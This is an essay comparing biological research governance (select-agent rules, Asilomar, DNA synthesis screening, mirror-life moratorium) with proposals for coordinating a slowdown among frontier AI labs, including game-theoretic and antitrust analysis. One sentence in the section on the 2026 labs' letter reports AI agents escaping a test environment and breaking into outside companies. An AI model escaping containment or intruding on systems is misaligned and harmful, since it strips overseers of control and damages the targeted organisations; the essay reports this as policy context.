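The US government relies on law to control the most dangerous known organisms. The Federal Select Agent Program covers listed pathogens and toxins in both private and public laboratories, with some exemptions. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program as a possible model for AI. Before working with a listed agent, a laboratory must register with one of two federal agencies, responsible for human health and for animals and plants respectively. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and inspectors visit before the work starts. The laboratory also needs plans against theft, infection and accidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

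By 2016, when about 300 laboratories and other bodies were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as a sign that risky behaviour would otherwise have been more common. Some laboratories never completed registration. By late 2021 the programme had also prevented about ten experiments that needed special approval. In each of these cases the rule changed what somebody did, though the numbers don't measure how many accidents it prevented. The favourable verdict on registration also comes partly from three former officials who had worked with the programme, so they were hardly neutral.

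The programme's main weakness is that it covers only a list of organisms that experts already know to be dangerous, not new ones that somebody might engineer. In the United States, new organisms fall under the NIH guidelines and other policies that bind only institutions with federal funding, so the strictest federal rules apply to the hazards that experts understand best. Canada, by contrast, requires a licence for all potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on engineered organisms, and makes applicants assess the risks themselves.

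Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the Canadian approach would suit AI better, because the worst risks from AI are also uncertain and new. They see both systems as precedents for licensing AI during research and development as well as at release. They doubt that governments could easily hire enough experts to inspect AI companies. Their proposal is a case for legislation, and biologists' success in regulating themselves doesn't support it.

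### The dispute over self-policing

By the definitions set out earlier, the NIH guidelines were a binding rule for anyone with a grant. Yet Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, present the first version as successful self-regulation that has lasted for four decades. They concede that later events, including several safety incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to suggest that scientists can't regulate themselves. They reply that history shows self-regulation is feasible. Researchers around the world were willing to put off exciting experiments, and the leaders were unusually open to other disciplines, the press and the public.

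Aidinoff and Kaiser look at the same years and conclude that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to earn the public's trust. They don't deny that the scientists acted first, or that NIH drew heavily on what the scientists had written, but they object to accounts that end there, because city councils, citizens and federal officials went on to change the rules and enforce them.

The two sides disagree more about whether the events count as self-regulation than about what happened. Scientists wrote most of the content of the rules, and a government agency supplied the penalties. If that counts as self-regulation, premise 1 is true, but the precedent includes a funder that could punish people. If it doesn't, the premise holds for little more than the seven months of the voluntary pause. Neither reading supports letting frontier labs govern themselves without any outside authority. Baskin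 and colleagues, who support the precedent, also describe the openness of the 1970s as never yet replicated, which counts against their case.

Other critics object to self-policing even where it works. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, argues that the Asilomar model misunderstands democracy. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises his view that the public good should shape a technology, and that the people who stand to profit from it should not define that good on their own. At a meeting like Asilomar, experts decide which risks deserve discussion, and they tend to choose technical ones that they know how to reduce. By the time the public hears about it, the experts have already decided whether and why to develop the technology, and everyone else can only accept that decision or protest against it.

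The organisers at Asilomar did control the discussion closely. Most participants were biologists, and the reporters who attended had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. But Berg thought the conference succeeded partly because its agenda was narrow, since experts could settle questions about plausible hazards but would have made no progress on larger ones. Berg judges these limits by whether scientists reached an agreement, while Hurlbut judges them by who took part in making it.

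In an essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, circulated by the Center for Genetics and Society, the critics also write that excluding the public may win acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. Blue and Hogan mention the fights over genetically modified food in the 1990s, when scientists' assurances about safety failed to calm people. That failure is hard to attribute to Asilomar, because people had many other reasons to dislike genetically modified food, including who owned the seeds.

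The original organisers' judgement may carry more weight. In 2000 many of them returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials to discuss whether the model still applied. Blue and Hogan report that they thought it no longer did, because opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and scientists had commercial conflicts of interest that undermined their claim to govern themselves. Both problems are at least as serious in AI today.

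### Research money and synthetic DNA

The US government returned to grant conditions when it wanted more DNA companies to screen their orders. Its screening guidance had been voluntary since 2010, and officials revised it in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. That autumn, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to go further, and OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. The framework encouraged companies to screen, but scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed it.

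The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave 26 April 2025 as the date the federal screening framework would start to apply to customers. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The government missed the order's deadline by fifteen months. In the meantime, the health department's ASPR web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, promised an update once a new framework was available. The existing framework was only executive policy, and it lost its force almost as soon as it took effect, though companies could go on screening under the IGSC's protocol.

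The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Under the old framework, companies largely vouched for themselves. An institution that breaks the new rules may lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements may also bring liability under the law against defrauding the government.

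As of December 2026, the policy is only starting to take effect, and its full requirements don't apply until October 2027. Experts who spoke to *Science* welcomed it with reservations, according to a Chinese-language summary, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with no guarantee of enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding, and hoped it would push companies to screen everyone. NTI says companies that sell only to private customers have little reason to do so, and wants Congress to pass a law that covers them.

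The May 2025 order also led to a second policy, on dangerous experiments. In July 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 rules for overseeing research that could be misused or could make pathogens more dangerous. The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It bans federal funding for such research rather than prohibiting everyone from doing it.

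Lead scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work falls into the dangerous category. The penalty for a violation or false statement is loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was planned to start in mid-November. Institutions have 180 days, until about mid-January 2027, to set up their reviews. Some infectious disease specialists fear that the policy will stop carefully regulated work that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks.

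### When the money is private

A government that relies on grants to influence research loses that influence where researchers can do without them, as happened in American fertility research. From 1980 the government in effect refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because its rules required each project to go through an ethics board that no longer existed. The research continued at private centres, funded by patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the refusal had removed the government's most direct means of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer even monitor the field.

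Frontier labs have been in the same position as those private centres from the start. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). NIH made 52,229 awards worth $28.4 billion in fiscal 2017, according to a lecture handout from the University of Maryland School of Medicine. Its whole budget has since grown to a little under $50 billion a year, so the four companies' planned spending is roughly fifteen times as large.

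The comparison is crude because the four companies don't spend all that money on frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, though both rent computing power from companies on the list. But NIH had power in the 1970s because the scientists had few other sources of funding. A biologist who lost a typical award, worth about half a million dollars in 2017, might have to close a laboratory, while a frontier lab can lose all its research grants without delaying its next model.

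### Other things a government can withhold

Governments have other things that AI companies want, including their business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends using federal purchasing to hold DNA suppliers to screening standards. She thinks conditions on access to the American market could also spread screening abroad, because foreign companies would adopt it to sell there. This seems plausible for DNA, since publicly funded scientists buy a lot of it. Frontier labs depend much less on any one government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is very little compared with the cost of data centres.

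A purchasing rule would do more if it were as broad as the NIH guidelines and required safeguards for every model a supplier develops, including those it never sells to the government. But the more a contract requires, the more likely a lab is to turn it down.

Safety conditions on public computing power would miss the companies that cause most of the concern about frontier AI. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power for AI, and the agency could attach safety conditions to that access as easily as it does to grants. But the people who need public compute are mostly academics who can't afford to train a frontier model.

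Export licences are backed by legal penalties, so they work even on companies that don't want a grant or a contract. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and could make a licence conditional on how a foreign buyer will guard and use the chips. Licensing gives it some influence over data centres abroad, but almost none over an American lab that trains its models on chips that never leave the country.

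Control over energy comes closest to the power Cambridge had over local research. A large data centre needs land, permits and an enormous supply of electricity, and the authorities who grant these can set terms regardless of who funds the project. Their leverage is greatest before construction, when the company still needs their approval. But the officials who approve a grid connection know about power supply, water and noise, and would need help to judge whether a model is dangerous. Companies can also look for an easier location, whereas Harvard and MIT were very unlikely to leave Cambridge. The Cambridge ordinance also governed the experiments themselves, while a condition on a power connection would not limit which models a lab trains unless it covered what happens inside the building.

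## How many people and companies have to agree

In 1974 few laboratories had the enzymes, plasmids and skill to do the experiments that Berg and his co-signatories wanted to put off. About 150 people came to Asilomar the next year, including many of the field's leaders. The field was small enough that an organizer could have got most researchers' agreement by telephone.

It is no longer possible in biology to get everyone who uses a common technique to agree to a pause. Gene splicing is routine in laboratories all over the world, and some of the people who do it are students or amateurs. iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, had five teams in 2004 and now attracts more than 300 a year. Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn, opened in 2010 to anyone who wanted to learn. Amateur groups in Europe and North America drafted codes of ethics in 2011, but an amateur who ignores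 them has no grant or university post to lose. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would have to agree to a new pause.

About 50 companies made synthetic DNA around 2010, and the IGSC's five founders estimated that they held about 80 percent of world capacity. The consortium has since added members but still quotes roughly the same share. That figure overstates the protection the consortium provides, because a customer refused by a member can order from a company outside it.

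The number of frontier labs depends on how "frontier" is defined. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs, and sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. How many companies have to agree also depends on the danger. An agreement to slow down the most capable models might at first need only the four or five companies that can train them. An agreement to stop AI from helping with cyberattacks or weapons would also need every developer who publishes open weights capable of providing that help.

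### From five actors to 150

Suppose that each actor keeps an agreement with probability *p*, and that each decides independently. All *n* of them then keep it with probability *p*^*n*:

| Number of actors | Group of about that size | All comply, if *p* = 0.95 | All comply, if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | IGSC founders, 2009 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Companies that signed at Seoul, 2024 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
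| 50 | Gene synthesis providers, around 2010 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 150 | Participants at Asilomar, 1975 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |

Fifty actors would each have to be about 99.5 percent reliable to do as well as five that are each 95 percent reliable.

By this arithmetic, 150 people who were each 95 percent likely to comply with the biologists' pause had about one chance in 2,000 of all complying, yet Cook-Deegan knew of no violation. Someone may have cheated without getting caught, but it seems more likely that most of the 150 never wanted to do the suspended experiments, and that those who did were watching one another.

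Frontier labs also watch one another, but in their case this can make an agreement more fragile. If five labs agree to slow down and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement for its own reasons, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will. If the labs act independently, usually only one of them defects in those cases, and the overall chance of three or more defections is about 0.1 percent. But if every lab abandons the agreement as soon as one does, to avoid falling behind, the whole agreement collapses in that 23 percent of cases, even though the chance of full compliance is still 77 percent.

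A lab that expects the agreement to collapse may defect first. If each of the five labs has a 95 percent chance of complying, each faces a 19 percent chance that at least one of the other four will defect. If this worry lowers every lab's chance of complying to 85 percent, the chance that all five comply falls to 44 percent. The chance that at least one of the other four defects rises to 48 percent, which gives each lab even less reason to comply.

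The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more formal model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both players pause, under others both race, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In some cases both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. The larger the prize for winning, the fewer agreements both players would rationally keep.

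Secrecy adds to the problem, because a lab may react to a rumour that a rival has cheated. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, as The New Indian Express points out. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a pause would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

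Rivals can also copy one another's good behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. Recruitment could plausibly spread practices that a company can adopt without falling behind its competitors, but it seems less likely that recruitment alone would persuade a company to fall months behind.

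### What holds a research community together

A university biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have had trouble benefiting from the work. A discovery did little for a scientist's career until a journal published it, and editors sent papers for review to others in the same small field. These reviewers also judged grant proposals and recommended candidates for jobs. Many had trained in one another's laboratories, so a breach would have been hard to hide and embarrassing to explain.

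Only some of this applies to employees of AI companies. Many of them trained in the same university departments, and they move between companies, so they presumably care what former colleagues think. But a frontier lab can sell access to a model without publishing how it built the model, so it doesn't need approval from a journal or from reviewers at rival companies. Employees also depend on their company for pay, shares and promotion, and it may forbid them to discuss their work with outsiders.

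Employees can still protest or leave, and frontier labs compete hard for them. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with helping bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Such dissent puts pressure on managers, but they still decide what to train.

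### Edited babies and mirror life

Since the 1970s, biologists have tried twice more to keep their whole field from doing something dangerous. One attempt, to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, failed. In November 2018, three years after scientists had called for a moratorium, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

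He Jiankui was punished only after the gene-edited girls had been born. Journals turned down his paper, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Thousands of laboratories were already using CRISPR, his gene-editing method. If 1,000 people can do something and each is 99.9 percent likely to refrain, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will do it.

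The campaign against mirror life has gone better so far. In December 2024, 38 authors warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. They backed the warning with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to create mirror life but gave up that goal because of their own analysis, The Straits Times reports in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large National Science Foundation grant for research on mirror cells, according to Mint.

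After the warning, the organisers held meetings in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute. Specialists met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026. Earlier that year, KZ24 reports, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and RAND had proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. Scientists still want to study individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

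But nobody has yet been able to break the moratorium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. So far, then, the moratorium shows that experts can agree early and that some will give up their own plans, but not that they would hold back from something they could already do. Even now, preventing mirror life is harder than the near-consensus among scientists might suggest, according to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026). Work on useful mirror molecules may bring a mirror cell closer, so someone has to decide where the permitted research ends.

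He Jiankui's experiment is in one way the better comparison for AI, because the ability to edit human embryos already existed and more people gained it every year as know-how spread.

### From the 2023 letter to the labs' own proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Few of the other prominent signatories ran a leading lab, so they were mostly asking other people to hold back, whereas Cohen and Boyer had put off their own experiments.

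In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

Employees of several frontier labs published the next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. They did not promise to slow down themselves or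 ask their employers to.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. OpenAI itself also endorsed the employees' letter, though thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes it as expecting the need to arise only "at some point in the future".

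Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. In the first step, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. After that, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

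The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, backed a slower pace. By Berkowitz's count, this exchange took nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

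By the end of November the United States had passed no law on the subject, though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also describes a trial rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

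The companies had never agreed on what counted as too fast, so it would be wrong to call Google a defector. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues named the types of experiment they wanted to stop, so a biologist could tell whether a colleague was doing one. The AI companies had endorsed a general direction but had not set a common limit. Anthropic's 14 days is at least a number that evaluators could check, but so far it applies to only one company. Thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

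### Collusion and market power

Amodei expected companies to run into legal trouble if they agreed to limit their own progress, and suggested that governments might have to mediate or waive antitrust rules. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that US courts treat an agreement between rivals as illegal in itself if its only purpose is to restrict output, even if the motives are good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court instead weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. Companies therefore face less legal risk if they fund safety research together but set their development schedules separately.

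The DNA companies had less to fear from this because they had agreed on how to check orders and which ones to refuse, not on how much DNA to make or how quickly to improve their products. The scientists of 1974 were not selling anything. Neither group is much of a precedent for frontier labs agreeing to slow the development of their products.

On 18 September four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. As evidence of intent, the plaintiffs cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. These are allegations, and the companies could have reached similar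 conclusions independently.

Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about exemptions suggests. Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators requires no coordination between competitors.

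Critics of the labs also worry about market power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of new rules, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. Karpf (2026) grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's fears may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead.

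The danger can be real despite that interest, and scientists at Asilomar also had something to gain from writing their own rules. But the interest is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit. Amodei largely agrees, writing in his second essay, as thezvi quotes it, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Companies outside the agreement

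A small group also has to consider how long its restraint will matter if others carry on. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. If the American labs were nine months ahead and agreed to work at half speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up after 18 months. The American labs would have made nine months' worth of progress in that time, so the agreement would have delayed the frontier by nine months.

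How much the leaders slow down affects how long the slowdown lasts, but not the total delay. If the lead is *L* months and the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their old pace, the others catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, by which time the leaders have given up *L* months of progress. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than the usual lead, so on these assumptions the leading American labs could not provide it on their own.

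The assumptions may be too pessimistic. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, so they would also slow down if the strongest models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which could lengthen the lead. Both measures would depend heavily on government enforcement.

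## What restraint costs a DNA company and an AI company

An agreement to hold back lasts only while the companies that signed it think it is worth keeping. IGSC members have screened their orders since 2009, though no law required it. They had several reasons to screen, and these did not have to be very strong because screening cost little.

### Why DNA companies screened

Most of the expense was paying people to review orders that the software had flagged. The International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), the mainly German group that wrote the first of the two 2009 standards, wanted a PhD biologist to do this, and some orders could take two hours. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at Berkeley, calls that a significant burden when the average order was worth only $10,000, but the figures in *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer 2017) suggest it was fairly light. If the biologist cost $100 an hour,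 a two-hour review would come to 2 percent of an average order, and only some orders needed review.

Checks are still fairly cheap. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes a cost of €100 for each flagged order and calls this conservative, since some companies say they can check a customer for $20.

The companies also feared that one bad order could harm them all. In June 2006 *The Guardian* revealed that one of its reporters had bought a tiny piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. The piece was harmless, but *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* suggests that companies took the story as a warning of the scandal that would follow if someone used their product to hurt people. When the International Gene Synthesis Consortium announced its protocol, the head of GENEART, a founding member company, said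 that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record".

Companies expected regulation too, and wanted a say in it. In the summer of 2006, seven of them formed an earlier consortium, partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong. They wanted to avoid another law like the 2004 smallpox statute, which a company might have broken by filling an innocent order. The consortium agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious customers, but the group relied on volunteers and gradually stopped meeting.

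Some large customers required their DNA suppliers to screen orders. The drug company AstraZeneca did so by 2010, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Losing a buyer of that size would cost a supplier far more than it would save by dropping the checks.

These are all commercial motives, but *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a 2012 working paper by Engelhardt and Maurer, says that idealistic executives clearly drove the effort. It adds that the small companies consistently argued for the higher standards, although they could presumably least afford them. So the low cost and the demanding customers may better explain why companies kept screening than why they started.

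### How large customers impose a standard

Maurer's theory is about how private standards survive when some companies would rather not follow them. He compares artificial DNA with coffee, tuna, fisheries, lumber and food processing. In each he finds at least one large buyer, which he calls an anchor firm, and many smaller suppliers. The suppliers have high fixed costs and earn little on each sale, so they need steady orders. Dropping a supplier inconveniences an anchor firm somewhat, but it may put the supplier out of business.

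Tuna is his simplest case. After newspapers reported in the 1980s that fishermen were killing dolphins, the largest processor, StarKist, announced that it would buy only tuna caught by dolphin-safe methods. Its two main competitors quickly did the same, and the three sold 84 percent of the canned tuna in the United States. Suppliers applied the higher standard to everything because that was cheaper than keeping separate facilities for other buyers. By 2007 fishing killed about 3,000 dolphins a year worldwide, down from 80,000.

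The anchor firms don't have to be unanimous. Once enough of them demand a standard, the remaining buyers can't cover the fixed costs of even one supplier that ignores it. How many is enough depends on the market. Demand fell short in coffee, where Western companies bought only about a fifth of what was grown under one shared code, and Maurer thought the code might disappear if growers stopped paying to comply.

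The risk of terrorism gives large customers more leverage over a DNA provider than the risk of ordinary accidents would. A company that sells twice as many ladders can expect about twice as many injuries. But a terrorist needs to obtain dangerous DNA only once, and may try a small provider as readily as a large one. The provider therefore takes on most of this risk as soon as it opens, which makes the risk another fixed cost and leaves the provider even more dependent on its big customers.

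A company can cheat by claiming to meet a high standard and charging accordingly, while saving the cost of compliance until someone catches it. Maurer argues that anchor firms have a reason to check their suppliers, because they gain nothing from a supplier's cheating and can lose sales if it becomes public. In the DNA industry, the IASB considered sending its members fake orders to see whether they noticed.

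This account differs from Loke's, in which groups mostly regulate themselves because they expect the government to act. Maurer thinks threats of regulation seldom produce strong private rules, because governments leave companies little discretion on issues they care about and don't press them on others. The DNA companies faced both a threat of regulation and pressure from AstraZeneca, so their case can't show which mattered more. AstraZeneca also deliberately let its suppliers decide how thorough the screening should be. They knew much more about the subject and would have to pay for it.

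### The standards war of 2009

The suppliers disagreed about how much to spend on screening. The IASB's five members were small German firms, and their draft code followed what many providers were already doing. Software would compare each order with a public database of known sequences, and a human expert would review any worrying match. If the expert confirmed the concern, the company would fill the order only after confirming that the customer was legitimate.

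In mid-2009 the two largest gene synthesis companies, GENEART in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed screening orders with software alone, without the experts. The software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have caught less. *Nature* reported the dispute in *Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands* (2009), where Maurer called it "a standards war that is a race to the bottom". He argued that one company with a lower standard could lower standards across the industry.

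The two companies dropped the proposal by September. Critics had objected that it was weaker than the screening companies already did, and neither firm could easily present weaker screening as progress.

The IASB finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November. Its five members adopted it, and a Shanghai company, Generay, soon became the first outside firm to sign. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) also describes a shared database of dangerous genes, which would lower costs by letting companies reuse one another's research. But Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the larger firms, GENEART and Blue Heron, were still evaluating the code, though both said it differed little from their own practice. They disliked its plan to leave technical details to a group of experts who would not answer to the companies.

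Both firms joined DNA2.0 and two others in the IGSC later that month. The IGSC protocol kept the human experts, and Issues in Science and Technology called it "remarkably similar" to the IASB code. The two differed mainly in who wrote them. Any company could help draft the IASB code, while five firms with most of the market wrote the IGSC protocol in private, and only members would have a say in changing it.

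The two biggest companies had pushed for cheaper screening without success, but the government's draft guidance revived that pressure. The draft asked companies to flag only orders whose closest match was an officially listed pathogen or toxin, which was less than either industry standard required. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that had wanted fast, cheap methods would embrace the government's version, and that others would have to follow.

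IGSC members kept their experts, but Maurer writes that many executives began to argue that they were already doing more than the US government asked, and that work on stronger private standards essentially stopped. His source is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the IASB code, which Maurer helped write. Both men had backed the side that the larger companies declined to join. Even so, a weak official standard plausibly gave companies an excuse to stop improving their own.

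### When screening pays

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might screen out of self-interest. Suppose a DNA company has revenue of 100 and keeps 20 percent of it as profit before paying for screening, which costs 2. Customers who insist on screening account for 40 of the revenue. Without screening, the company would lose those customers and the 8 of profit they bring, so screening leaves it 6 better off. At this margin, screening is profitable as long as the customers who insist on it bring in more than 10 of revenue.

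The calculation changes if other customers prefer a company that doesn't screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, argues that this is a real danger. He writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and that "providers that skip screening may win the order". If such rivals took 30 of the company's revenue, it would lose 6 of profit, which would cancel out its gain from screening. If they took more, screening would leave the company worse off.

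In 2010 Issues in Science and Technology had argued, to the contrary, that the industry did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its argument was that screening cost so little compared with a company's other expenses that skipping it gave no real price advantage, and that the black market was too small to support a business.

Falling prices may explain part of the disagreement. A human review takes as long for a cheap order as for an expensive one, and NTI warns that as DNA gets cheaper, the fixed costs of screening strain the voluntary system. If prices in the example halved while the number of orders stayed the same, the customers who insist on screening would bring in only 4 of profit. After paying 2 for screening, the company would be 2 better off instead of 6. If prices fell to a quarter, it would only break even. Automation, however, lowers the cost of screening, and *Competitive Compliance*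 (2026), from the American think tank AEI, points to the low-cost tools now available.

Gammack doesn't name an order that his company lost this way, and he wants a law that would bind his competitors too. But RAND describes the same incentive in Europe, where companies that screen can face higher costs or slower deliveries than those that don't, while society gets most of the benefit. RAND puts the net benefit of voluntary guidance in the European Union at €193 million a year, and of mandatory screening at about €4.6 billion. These totals depend heavily on guesses about rare disasters, but the gap between them comes mainly from how many companies would screen under each, which is what worries Gammack.

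### The same sum for a frontier lab

A frontier lab that checks its customers or filters its model's answers pays a cost similar to a DNA company's. Holding back a new model is different because the lab loses sales, and how many it loses depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose again that revenue is 100 and the profit margin is 20 percent. The lab thinks its new model needs several more months of safety work. Releasing it too early would drive away customers who bring in 10 of revenue, so the delay preserves 2 of profit. If rivals also wait, the lab ends up slightly better off. If they release better models in the meantime, customers who bring in 30 of revenue might switch to them, and the lab would lose 6 of profit to save 2.

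| Case | Profit kept from customers who insist | Cost of checks | Profit lost to rivals | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA company screens, other customers stay | 8 | 2 | 0 | +6 |
| DNA company screens, rivals that don't screen take 30 of revenue | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Lab delays, rivals wait too | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
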